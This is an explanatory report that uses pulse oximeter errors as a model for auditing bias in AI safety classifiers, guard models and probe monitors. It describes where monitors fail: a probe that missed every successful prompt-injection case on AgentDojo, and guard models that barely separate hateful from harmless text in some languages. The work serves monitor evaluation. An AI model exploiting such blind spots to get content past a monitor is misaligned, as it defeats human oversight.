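# Pulse oximeter confounds as a model for auditing bias in AI safety classifiers

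## How a pulse oximeter and a safety classifier produce a reading

A pulse oximeter is a fingertip clip that shines light through the tissue and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the arteries (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells) has oxygen bound to it. A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's prompts, outputs or actions for harm or rule-breaking and flags those that score above a threshold. Each reduces an indirect signal to one number that people act on, and each can err repeatedly in the same direction on a recognisable kind of input. Doctors know the main conditions that make oximeter readings misleading (carbon monoxide, abnormal haemoglobin, cyanide, anaemia and skin pigmentation), and laboratories have measured the size of the error for several of them. A similar list, with each entry checked against a more trusted measurement, might also work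 for AI classifiers, but nobody has yet established this as a method.

*Gas Geyser-Related Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Presenting as Stroke Mimic and Syncope* (Reddy, Mrganayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 58 who collapsed while bathing in a small bathroom with a gas water heater and sealed vents. He reached the emergency department at about 07:15, awake but disoriented. He had had a stroke five months before, so the doctors first suspected another one. His pulse oximeter showed 98%, a normal value. A brain scan found no new stroke, and the doctors began to suspect the bathroom. At about 08:45, a co-oximeter showed that carbon monoxide had taken up 33% of his haemoglobin, which left at most 67% to carry oxygen. A co-oximeter is the laboratory instrument that measures each form of haemoglobin in a blood sample, and it serves as the reference for pulse oximeters. He recovered the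 same day on high-flow oxygen. A second patient in the report, a woman of 45, also had a pulse oximeter reading of 98%, with carbon monoxide on 24.1% of her haemoglobin.

Nothing suggests that either oximeter was faulty. The way an oximeter uses light explains how a working device can show 98% for such blood.

### From light to a percentage

Haemoglobin changes colour when it binds oxygen. It absorbs more red light (660 nanometres) without oxygen and more near-infrared light (940 nanometres) with it. The clip therefore holds two small lamps, one for each wavelength, and a detector that measures how much light comes through.

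The trouble is everything else in the finger. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb light too, in amounts that nobody knows beforehand. Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024), in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, credit the solution to Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, who presented it in 1974. Aoyagi's method relies on the part of the signal that moves with the pulse. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so a little more arterial blood stands in the way of the light and a little less light gets through. Engineers call the pulsing part of the signal AC and the steady part DC, after alternating and direct current. The pulse accounts for only 2% to 5% of the total absorption, according to Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. The device divides AC by DC for each colour, and then divides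 the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

The divisions are there to remove nuisances. Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024), in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, fed oximeters artificial light signals from a simulator. In one setting the red signal pulsed by 13 millivolts on a steady level of 2,000, and the infrared signal by 20 on 2,000, so R was 13/20, or 0.65. Now put something in the way that halves all the red light. The red fraction becomes 6.5/1,000, which is the same as 13/2,000, and R does not move. A filter that dims red more than infrared cancels just as well, because each colour has its own division. What does not cancel is anything that changes the pulsing and the steady part of one colour by different factors. (In theory skin colour should cancel too; in patients it does not do so completely.)

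R depends on oxygen saturation because the pulsing blood is a mixture of two absorbers. The more of its haemoglobin carries oxygen, the less red and the more infrared it absorbs, and the lower R falls. Blaney, Sassaroli and Fantini (2024), in *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial saturation and the ratio-of-ratios*, derive the relation from the physics of light in tissue. With SaO2 for the true saturation of arterial blood, it has the form

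SaO2 ≈ (A + B·R) / (C + D·R)

A and C depend only on how strongly the two forms of haemoglobin absorb red light, which is known. B and D depend on how strongly they absorb infrared light and on the ratio of the distance infrared light travels inside the pulsing blood to the distance red light travels there. Blaney and colleagues know of no definitive way to measure these distances in a living finger, and expect them to differ from person to person. They suggest that pulse oximetry works as well as it does because only the ratio of the distances enters the formula.

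Manufacturers get round the unknown by calibration. They reduce the oxygen in the blood of healthy volunteers under controlled conditions, record R, draw arterial blood at the same time, and fit a curve from R to the saturation in the blood sample. The device then converts every later R with that curve, often stored as a look-up table, and displays the result as SpO2, its estimate of SaO2. A common textbook version is a straight line:

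SpO2 = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.5 gives 97.5%, and an R of 1 gives 85%. The line has some physical basis. If infrared light travels 0.65 times as far through the pulsing blood as red light does, Blaney and colleagues' formula gives a similar line, about 108 − 23R, near R = 1.

Real devices use their own curves, which manufacturers keep secret. In bench tests by Narayana Swamy and colleagues, devices displayed 96% to 98% at an R of 0.65, where the textbook line gives just under 94%. At an R of 1.4, they displayed 66% to 76%, where the line gives 75%. Part of the gap may arise because most of the devices used infrared light at 880 nanometres rather than 940. Narayana Swamy and colleagues suspect that the wide spread at low saturation comes from a shortage of volunteer data, which is plausible because researchers will only lower a healthy person's oxygen so far.

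*Pulse Oximetry* (Moon, Daino and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial devices are calibrated for saturations of roughly 70% to 100%, and that readings lose accuracy below 80% and become unreliable below 70%. It also describes a failure relevant to any instrument with a fitted curve. When the pulse is too weak or the finger moves too much, the device may be unable to compute a valid R, and its algorithm falls back on a value near 1. The display then shows about 85%, whatever the true saturation is. A clinician who does not know this may mistake the failed measurement for a real low saturation.

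As Al-Halawani and colleagues state, all of this assumes that the relation between R and saturation is the same in everybody, so the volunteers can represent every later patient.

### Functional and fractional saturation

"Oxygen saturation" has two definitions, and the man in the bathroom fell into the gap between them. Functional saturation is oxygenated haemoglobin as a share of the haemoglobin still able to carry oxygen. Fractional saturation is oxygenated haemoglobin as a share of all haemoglobin, including forms that cannot carry oxygen, such as carboxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide) and methaemoglobin (a chemically altered form):

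Functional = oxygenated / (oxygenated + deoxygenated)

Fractional = oxygenated / (oxygenated + deoxygenated + carboxyhaemoglobin + methaemoglobin)

In a healthy person, functional and fractional saturation are nearly equal. Suppose that of every 100 haemoglobin molecules, 33 hold carbon monoxide, 66 hold oxygen and one is empty. The functional saturation is then 66 out of 67, or 98.5%, and the fractional saturation is 66 out of 100, or 66%.

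SpO2 estimates the functional figure. A standard oximeter uses two wavelengths and can distinguish only two substances (Jubran, 2015, *Pulse oximetry*), so its makers have to assume that other forms of hemoglobin are absent. A co-oximeter uses more wavelengths and can measure those forms too. A reading of 98% can therefore be close to the functional saturation of blood that has lost a third of its carrying capacity. (Carbon monoxide also distorts the light signal itself, which is a separate fault.) The doctors' target quantity, meaning what they needed to know, was nearer to the fractional figure. Quaresima and colleagues note that SaO2 can mean either figure, so a comparison between an oximeter and a blood sample is hard to interpret until someone specifies which.

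### From text to a flag

A safety classifier follows a similar series of steps. Its input is a prompt, a model's answer, or the record of what an AI agent has done so far. The classifier turns the input into features, which are numbers that describe it. In the simplest design, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are set in training, when developers supply examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. A classifier applied to a running AI system is called a monitor.

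Safety classifiers differ mainly in where their features come from. A text filter is a fairly small model that uses only the words, and its features may be as crude as word counts. Developers can also have a large language model judge the exchange, either by giving it instructions or by training it further on labelled cases. A probe instead takes its features from the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while processing the input.

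Probes are attractive in practice because the monitored model has already done most of the computing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on synthetic data to identify conversations that could lead to significant harm. On realistic data from other sources, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They propose using probes as a first filter and sending flagged cases to a check that takes more computation, much as a doctor sends blood to the laboratory when an oximeter reading looks wrong.

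A probe needs a reference, just as a pulse oximeter needs a blood sample to check it against, because it does not directly measure what the model intends. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that because the model computes its activations from the text it is given, they cannot contain information about the outcome that was not already in that text or in whatever else went into the computation. A probe may extract this information with less computation or less training data, but it has no privileged access to hidden intent.

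Unlike a pulse oximeter, a safety classifier has no physical law connecting its input to its flag. Someone who knows the absorption spectrum of a new dye can often work out whether it will raise or lower R. Nobody can reliably predict how a turn of phrase will affect a trained classifier, because its weights are learned from the training data and their effects are mostly discovered through testing.

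### Two kinds of error, and which way a high number points

Any alarm threshold produces a false negative rate, the share of dangerous cases the instrument misses, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. A threshold that requires stronger evidence of danger lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

A high SpO2 reading is reassuring, whereas a high classifier score is a warning. An oximeter that reads too high therefore hides danger, while a classifier that scores too high raises a false alarm. This makes the word "overestimates" confusing when comparing the two, so it is safer to call an error falsely reassuring when it hides danger and falsely alarming when it reports danger where there is none.

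Error rates also depend on the threshold, so a classifier can have a good summary score and still make many errors at a particular threshold. Researchers often describe a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal, and its AUROC was 0.92. Gao then applied a threshold, fixed in advance, meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold the probe missed all 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once in ten attempts.

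Gao had required 40 such cases beforehand and so labels the result as short of support, but two more cases could hardly have made the probe perform well. Monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text did better on two other benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of their targets at the 5% threshold. Those monitors are useful, but a reader who saw only the AUROCs would expect them to catch more.

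The classifier's threshold is the counterpart of the oximeter's calibration curve, and either can be wrong if the cases used to fit it differ from the cases it is later applied to. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false positive rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent harmless cases are needed to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 5%. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee how many dangerous cases the monitor will catch.

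The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of a harmless task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten steps and 64% after twenty. To interpret an error rate, readers therefore need to know whether it applies to a step, a conversation or a whole task.

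Oximetry has its own version of the misleading summary figure. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) looks at readings of 90% or more in people whose arterial saturation was below 90%, a falsely reassuring error that doctors call occult hypoxaemia. Oximeter and blood agreed acceptably on average. Yet the error turned up in 6.6% of the observations from people with light skin and 18.9% of those from people with dark skin. (These are shares of all observations. A false negative rate would divide by the observations with low arterial saturation only, and would come out higher.)

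### The confound table

A confound is a property of the input, other than the quantity being measured, that makes the reading misleading in a predictable way. Medical reviews have listed the oximeter's confounds for decades, often only by name. The table of limitations in Jubran's review has entries such as "Dyes", "Anemia" and "Nail polish", but doesn't give the direction or size of their effects on the reading. The list is adequate as a reminder, but someone deciding whether to believe a particular reading of 98% needs those details too.

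In the rest of this report, a confound table has five columns. The first entry is methylene blue, a dye that doctors sometimes inject into a vein. Moon and colleagues report the direction and size of its effect, and the mechanism follows from the formula for R. The dye travels in the pulsing blood, so dividing AC by DC does not remove its effect.

| Column | What it records | Entry for methylene blue |
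|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the confound changes the reading | The dye absorbs red light in the pulsing blood, which raises R |
| Direction of error | Falsely reassuring or falsely alarming | Falsely alarming: SpO2 drops while arterial oxygen stays stable |
| Size | How far the reading departs from the reference | A drop of 10–15%, for up to 30 minutes |
| Means of detection | How a user can tell that the confound is present | The drug chart, and a sudden fall soon after the injection |
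| Remedy | What to do about it | Check arterial blood if in doubt; otherwise wait for the dye to clear |

The size column is the hardest to fill in. It requires a reference standard, which is a measurement that people trust more than the reading, and someone must have taken both measurements on the same cases. This is straightforward for methylene blue. For a classifier that scores "harm", the reference is usually a human judgement, and people disagree about harm far more than laboratories disagree about haemoglobin.

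### Earlier uses of oximetry as a lesson for AI

Writers on medical AI have used the oximeter as an example for at least five years, nearly always to discuss skin colour. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Researchers* (2021) reports on a paper by Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, and James Zou, who works on biomedical data. Zou calls the device "an instructive example" of what happens when developers calibrate a technology without varied data. The article also cites a review by Zou and colleagues of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Fewer than 13% of the public performance summaries reported sex, gender, race or ethnicity. *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care* (2021) also opens with the oximeter. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix for Pulse Oximeters* uses it to argue for testing health technology on each subgroup of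 patients, and mentions risk-assessment algorithms among the tools with a similar problem.

Other writers worry about the oximeter as a source of data. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* (2026) warns that a model trained on skewed saturation readings would perpetuate the skew, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) extends the warning to every model that takes oxygen saturation as an input. ICCN's *we have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026), a commentary by the respiratory therapist Javier Amador-Castaneda, criticizes fairness audits for examining the algorithm and ignoring the sensor that feeds it.

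The commentary cites an experiment by Martins and colleagues that supports this. They trained two models to predict deaths, identical except that one received the oximeter's saturation and the other the saturation from arterial blood. Among patients whose oximeter had read at least 3% too high, the false negative rate was 37% for the model given the blood value and 41% for the model given the oximeter value. The effect is modest and comes from one retrospective dataset, but the design isolates the cause well.

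None of these writers treats the classifier's own score as the reading and asks for a list of what distorts it. Five searches in December 2026, two of preprints and three of the open web, found nobody who applies oximetry to safety classifiers, but so few searches are weak evidence that no such work exists. Researchers who study monitors have reached some of the same concerns through statistics. Gao, for example, asks that any claim about a monitor specify eight things, including the target, the population used for calibration and the unit on which an alarm counts.

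## Inputs mistaken for another kind: carbon monoxide, methaemoglobin and misleading words

A standard pulse oximeter can distinguish only two kinds of haemoglobin, so it treats any other kind as a mixture of those two. Carbon monoxide therefore makes the reading falsely reassuring, while methaemoglobin pulls it towards a fixed value, which may be too low or too high. Safety classifiers make comparable errors when harmless text shares vocabulary with harmful text, when harmful text lacks that vocabulary, and when they can barely process the language of the input.

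### One ratio for several haemoglobins

Reynolds, Palayiwa and colleagues (1993), in *The Effect of Dyshemoglobins on Pulse Oximetry*, calculated these errors from how strongly each form of haemoglobin absorbs the oximeter's two colours. They used the following values, in litres per millimole per centimetre:

| Form of haemoglobin | Red light (660 nm) | Infrared light (940 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Deoxygenated (D) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
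| Oxygenated (O) | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Carboxyhaemoglobin (C) | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Methaemoglobin (M) | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Their model treats blood as a clear solution that absorbs light without scattering it. R is then the total red absorption divided by the total infrared absorption:

R = (0.80·D + 0.08·O + 0.07·C + 0.81·M) / (0.20·D + 0.30·O + 0.00·C + 0.64·M)

The letters stand for each form's share of all haemoglobin, so they add up to 1. Healthy blood contains almost no C or M, so D is 1 − O. That leaves one unknown, and each value of R corresponds to one saturation. A third form of haemoglobin adds a second unknown, but the device still has only one R, and many mixtures produce the same R.

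Suppose 68% of a patient's haemoglobin carries oxygen, 30% carries carbon monoxide and 2% is empty. The red total is 0.091 and the infrared total is 0.208, so R is about 0.44. A patient with no carbon monoxide, whose haemoglobin is 93% oxygenated and 7% empty, has almost the same R. An oximeter that followed this model would display 93% for both patients, although the poisoned patient's fractional saturation is only 68%.

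### Carbon monoxide

A pulse oximeter hardly detects carboxyhaemoglobin, and displays roughly the saturation of the remaining haemoglobin. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* gives the usual explanation, that carboxyhaemoglobin and oxygenated haemoglobin absorb red light alike, so the oximeter cannot distinguish them. This is often shortened to "the oximeter counts carbon monoxide as oxygen", which is less accurate. The two absorption coefficients are similar for red light (0.07 against 0.08), but carboxyhaemoglobin absorbs almost no infrared light at 940 nanometres.

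In the example, counting the carbon monoxide as oxygen gives 98%, and ignoring it gives the functional saturation, 68/70 or 97%. The two descriptions differ more when the remaining haemoglobin is short of oxygen. With 30% carboxyhaemoglobin, 35% oxygenated and 35% empty, counting the carbon monoxide as oxygen gives 65%, while the functional saturation is 50% and the formula gives 47%. So the displayed reading still drops if a poisoned patient's lungs fail, but it does not show how much oxygen-carrying capacity the carbon monoxide has taken up.

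The 93% figure for the first example is approximate, because real blood scatters light and real devices use fitted curves. Reynolds and colleagues therefore also pumped donated blood through an artificial finger with a commercial oximeter probe on it, added carbon monoxide in steps, and compared the display with a six-wavelength co-oximeter. The lines they fitted at 22.5% and 39.3% carboxyhaemoglobin imply displays of about 96% and 98% when functional saturation is 97%, though the slope of the second line is quite uncertain. A reasonable estimate for the example is therefore a display of about 95%, 27 points above the fractional saturation.

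In 1987 Barker and Tremper gave carbon monoxide to dogs, with an oximeter on the tongue, and found that the display exceeded fractional saturation by nearly the percentage of carboxyhaemoglobin. Reynolds and colleagues add that this holds only when the remaining haemoglobin is full of oxygen. *Pulse oximetry in severe carbon monoxide poisoning* (1998) reviews the records of 30 patients who had carbon monoxide on more than 25% of their haemoglobin. The oximeter consistently overestimated fractional saturation, usually by somewhat less than the carboxyhaemoglobin level. Its reading did not correlate with that level, so doctors could not use it to judge how badly a patient was poisoned. They have to suspect carbon monoxide from other evidence, such as a gas heater in a sealed bathroom.

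The apparent size of this error depends on the reference. The display of 95% in the example is 27 points too high against fractional saturation, but only 2 points too low against functional saturation, which would be hard to notice among the device's ordinary errors. Jubran reports that in critically ill patients with saturations of 90% or more, the average difference between oximeter and reference is less than 2 points and the standard deviation less than 3. A laboratory could test an oximeter on poisoned blood, score it against functional saturation and record a good result. Some reference instruments have the same fault. Older blood gas analysers calculate saturation from other properties of the sample, and *Tips for avoiding common mistakes* warns that their result wrongly includes the haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide. An entry for carbon monoxide in a confound table therefore means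 little unless its size column names the kind of saturation used as the reference.

### Methaemoglobin and the pull towards 85%

Methaemoglobin absorbs both colours strongly, adding a large amount to the top and bottom of the fraction. R therefore moves towards methaemoglobin's own ratio and responds less and less to the oxygen in the rest of the blood. Barker, Tremper and Hyatt found in dogs in 1989 that at high methaemoglobin concentrations the display settled near 85%, whatever the functional saturation. They attributed this to R approaching 1, which corresponds to about 85% on the calibration curve.

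Reynolds and colleagues calculate from the absorption values that R should approach 1.26 and the display 65%. In their artificial finger, however, the display tended towards 85–90%, close to the result in dogs. They attribute the gap mainly to scattering by red blood cells, which the simple theory leaves out. They also show that shifting the red lamp from 660 to 670 nanometres considerably changes the predicted effect of methaemoglobin. Manufacturing tolerances alone can shift a lamp by up to 15 nanometres, although the probe in their experiment had a component that identified its lamps' wavelengths to the oximeter.

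Because the display moves towards a fixed value, it can read above or below functional saturation. At 39.5% methaemoglobin, the line fitted to the artificial-finger data gives a display of 93% when functional saturation is 100%, which is falsely alarming, and about 79% when functional saturation is 50%, which is falsely reassuring. The display matches functional saturation at about 90%. A 50-point fall in functional saturation lowers the display by about 14 points.

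In the model, a two-wavelength oximeter always reads higher than fractional saturation, because fractional saturation also counts methaemoglobin as lost capacity. In the example with a functional saturation of 50%, fractional saturation is about 30% and the display is almost 50 points above that. Reynolds and colleagues point out that a well-known review by Kelleher wrongly described errors in both directions against fractional saturation, and that Ralston, Webb and Runciman (1991) repeated the mistake in *Potential errors in pulse oximetry III*. These specialists knew the confound well but got the direction wrong because they mixed up the two reference measures.

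Smaller amounts of methaemoglobin can also matter. Moon and colleagues describe a 43-year-old woman whose reading fell from 98% to between 85% and 87% after an injection of prilocaine, a local anaesthetic, and stayed there although she was receiving oxygen. A co-oximeter measured her methaemoglobin at 10.6%. Her reading fell further than expected from the formula of Reynolds and colleagues, which gives about 92% for such blood if the rest of the haemoglobin is fully saturated with oxygen.

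A reading of 85% has at least three possible causes. The patient may be short of oxygen, the blood may contain methaemoglobin, or the device may have lost the pulse and produced an R near 1. A clinician cannot tell these apart from the number alone, but a reading that stays near 85% while the patient breathes extra oxygen is a reason to send blood to the laboratory.

### More wavelengths

When one ratio can't determine all the unknowns, the remedy is to measure at more wavelengths. Barker, Curry and colleagues (2006), in *Measurement of Carboxyhemoglobin and Methemoglobin by Pulse Oximetry*, tested a fingertip device that uses eight. Ten volunteers breathed carbon monoxide until it occupied 15% of their haemoglobin, and ten others received sodium nitrite to produce methaemoglobin. Jubran reports an average error of −1.22 points for carboxyhaemoglobin, with a standard deviation of 2.19, and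 an average error of zero for methaemoglobin, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

The device did less well outside these conditions. In another volunteer study that Jubran reviews, it could not measure carboxyhaemoglobin once arterial saturation fell below 85%. In emergency patients with suspected poisoning, the average error stayed under 3 points, but the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the individual differences, ran from −11.6 to 14.1, so a reading of 10% could belong to someone with almost no carbon monoxide or to someone with more than 20%. Relias Media's *Problems with Pulse Oximetry in Screening for Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* summarises a Utah emergency department study that found false positives in 9% of patients and false negatives in 18%. A fingertip device with extra wavelengths can detect carbon monoxide, but a doctor who needs to rule out poisoning still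 has to send blood to a laboratory.

### Words that appear in both harmful and harmless text

The simplest text classifiers have a limitation much like the two-wavelength oximeter's. A classifier that counts words has a single weight for the word "gay", whether it appears in an attack or an ordinary mention. If the word appears mainly in abusive messages in the training data, that weight rises, and "my gay brother got married" scores higher than the same sentence without the adjective. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues found that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they are over-represented in abusive training examples, and proposed synthetic test sentences to measure the effect.

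Eight years later, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in seven current systems. They ran the systems on 308,308 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were filters that developers use to remove unwanted text from training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two trained classifiers. The other three were guardrails, language models that label the prompts and answers of a running system as safe or unsafe.

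The comparison between identity groups used sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Llama-Guard also flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mentioned women, against 19.4% for men. In the most extreme result, it flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned people from Central America and 26.2% of those about other regions.

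These differences are large, but they do not isolate the effect of the identity term. The list of sexual terms flags any sentence that contains a listed word, and it flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. Their sexual vocabulary alone could therefore explain the guardrails' verdicts. The same objection applies more weakly to the transgender sentences, because the list flagged 76.8% of them, compared with 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Isolating the effect would require changing the identity term in otherwise identical sentences, much as Reynolds and colleagues added carbon monoxide to the same blood.

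The human judgements in this audit need similar care. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged and 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. These figures can't be read as false positive rates among flagged text, because the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and the students weighed the disadvantages of removing a text against those of keeping it rather than judging whether it was harmful. Their agreement was also moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sizes of the two subsets in the paper, 72,659 and 257,210, also add up to more than the stated total. The individual examples are still persuasive. One filter flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart, and Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", in the category of unethical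 acts.

### Testing words and harm separately

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison using HateCheck, a public set of test sentences that people wrote to probe hate-speech detectors, and its versions in ten other languages. HateCheck labels "That's only natural for a queer like you" hateful and "We fought hard for queer rights" harmless, so a system cannot classify both correctly from the word "queer" alone.

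Sabadin and colleagues built two groups of sentences in each language. One group held 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, including replies that quote hateful remarks to reject them, neutral mentions of identity groups and friendly swearing. The other held 138 to 145 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, which they call implicit hate. They tested a keyword list, a trained toxicity classifier and three guard models (Qwen3Guard with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion). For most languages, the guard models classified all the hateful sentences but only a random sample of at least 418 harmless ones.

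The table shows the share of each group that the systems flagged in English and in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters). A useful system would flag a much larger share of the hateful sentences than of the harmless ones.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: implicit hate flagged | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: implicit hate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
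| Keyword list | 52.7% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 85.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 91.4% | 19.9% | 22.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 99.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |

In English, the keyword list flagged harmless sentences more often than hateful ones. Identity terms such as "gay" and "black" appeared in much of the implicit hate it caught and caused many of its false alarms. When the researchers put very common words back on the list, it missed fewer hateful sentences (45.7%, down from 60.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (70.2%, up from 52.7%).

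The guard models did much better than the toxicity classifier, so they must use more than single words. In English, the AUROC for ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones was 0.52 for the toxicity classifier, 0.84 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard. Individual English speakers who labelled the same sentences scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the "harmless" sentences hateful, so the models had a low standard to meet.

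The small Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 65% of the replies that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it, and 52% of the friendly uses of slurs by members of the group concerned. When Röttger and colleagues introduced HateCheck in 2021, they found that four earlier systems classified only about 18% to 40% of such friendly uses correctly, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many examples of harmless swearing and few of reclaimed slurs. If so, the error depends on which meanings of a word the training examples covered, and more varied examples might reduce it.

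The same problem can cause false reassurance when a classifier misses harm. The toxicity classifier missed 42.1% of English implicit hate, and the larger Qwen3Guard missed 8.6%. Other kinds of harm may be harder to detect from words. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends it to a child of 13 may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. No classifier can separate the two cases from the message alone, because the words are identical. It would also need the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation, much as an oximeter needs extra wavelengths to distinguish more kinds of haemoglobin. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so the size of this error is unknown.

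The measured figures are best treated as rough. The guard models were built to judge requests to AI systems, and PolyGuard in particular may flag a quoted insult because its policy is broad. The test sentences come from templates, and only about 20 templates in each language cover implicit hate. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops tools to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and they would benefit if buyers accepted that vocabulary is the wrong thing to detect. Their data supports the finding that existing systems rely heavily on form, but it does not test their further claim that a system designed around behaviour would do better.

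### Scores that settle at a default

The right-hand half of the table shows a pattern close to the oximeter's 85% reading. In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of harmless sentences and 22.9% of hateful ones. PolyGuard flagged 56.7% and 60.0%. Whether a sentence was hateful made almost no difference to the chance of a flag, so users could learn almost nothing from a flag or its absence. Qwen3Guard left most sentences unflagged, which is falsely reassuring, while PolyGuard raised many false alarms and still missed 40% of the hateful sentences.

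The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, on either side of its threshold of 0.5. It could barely rank hateful sentences above harmless ones in either language (AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.62). It therefore missed more hate in French (54.3%) and raised more false alarms in Portuguese (57.8%). Moving the threshold for one language would reduce one kind of error and increase the other without making the scores much more informative, just as subtracting a constant from an oximeter's reading would not restore its response to oxygen in blood with high levels of methaemoglobin.

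A default can also look like good performance. The keyword list flagged none of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi, so a report that gave only false positive rates would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language. Nearly equal flag rates for harmful and harmless text in the same language reveal the fault. This check needs labelled examples of both kinds, whereas a clinician can notice a suspicious 85% without any.

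Some difference between languages would appear by chance, even if a system worked equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues estimated how much by shuffling the results between languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard, they expected chance alone to produce a gap of 23.5 points between the best and worst miss rates. The actual gap, between English and romanised Hindi, was 68.6 points.

Larger models helped in most languages but did not remove the problem. Qwen3Guard's average AUROC across the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi was 0.65 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic, the AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers told hateful sentences from harmless ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind) of 0.86 for the Arabic sentences and 0.92 for the Hindi ones, so the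 sentences were readable.

### What anyone can predict before testing

The comparison between haemoglobins and words is weakest when it comes to prediction. Chemists can measure how a form of haemoglobin absorbs light before anyone uses an oximeter on a patient who has it. *Absorption spectra of human fetal and adult oxyhemoglobin, de-oxyhemoglobin, carboxyhemoglobin, and methemoglobin* (1991) reports such measurements from 450 to 1,000 nanometres. The spectra of fetal and adult haemoglobin differed slightly, but so little at the oximeter's two wavelengths that the researchers could rule out fetal haemoglobin as a confound, and doctors can safely use the device on newborn babies.

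Testing is still necessary, even when physics can predict the error. Taylor-Williams, Spicer and colleagues (2022) note in *Noninvasive hemoglobin sensing and imaging* that laboratories often measure these spectra after extracting the haemoglobin from red blood cells, which removes the scattering caused by the cells. Reynolds and colleagues think this scattering explains most of the gap between the 65% they predicted for methaemoglobin and the 85–90% they observed. Still, the spectra were enough to predict that methaemoglobin would pull the reading towards a fixed value, and to predict the effect of carbon monoxide to within a few points.

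A trained classifier's documentation can be misleading about which languages it handles badly. PolyGuard's training languages include Hindi and Arabic, yet it was worst at separating hateful from harmless sentences in those two. The toxicity classifier's training languages include English but not Dutch or Portuguese, yet it ranked sentences better in Dutch (0.63) and Portuguese (0.62) than in English (0.52). A confound table based on the lists of supported languages would have had several entries in the wrong place. The keyword list is an exception because anyone can read it and predict what it will miss. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is normally written, so it was predictable before the test that the list would flag no Hindi written in Latin letters.

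## Correct readings of the wrong quantity: cyanide, anaemia and proxy measures

Carbon monoxide and methaemoglobin alter the light that reaches an oximeter's detector. Cyanide too can kill a patient whose display shows 98%, but it barely changes the light signal, so the reading is roughly right. The reading is still falsely reassuring because the patient's cells can't use the oxygen properly.

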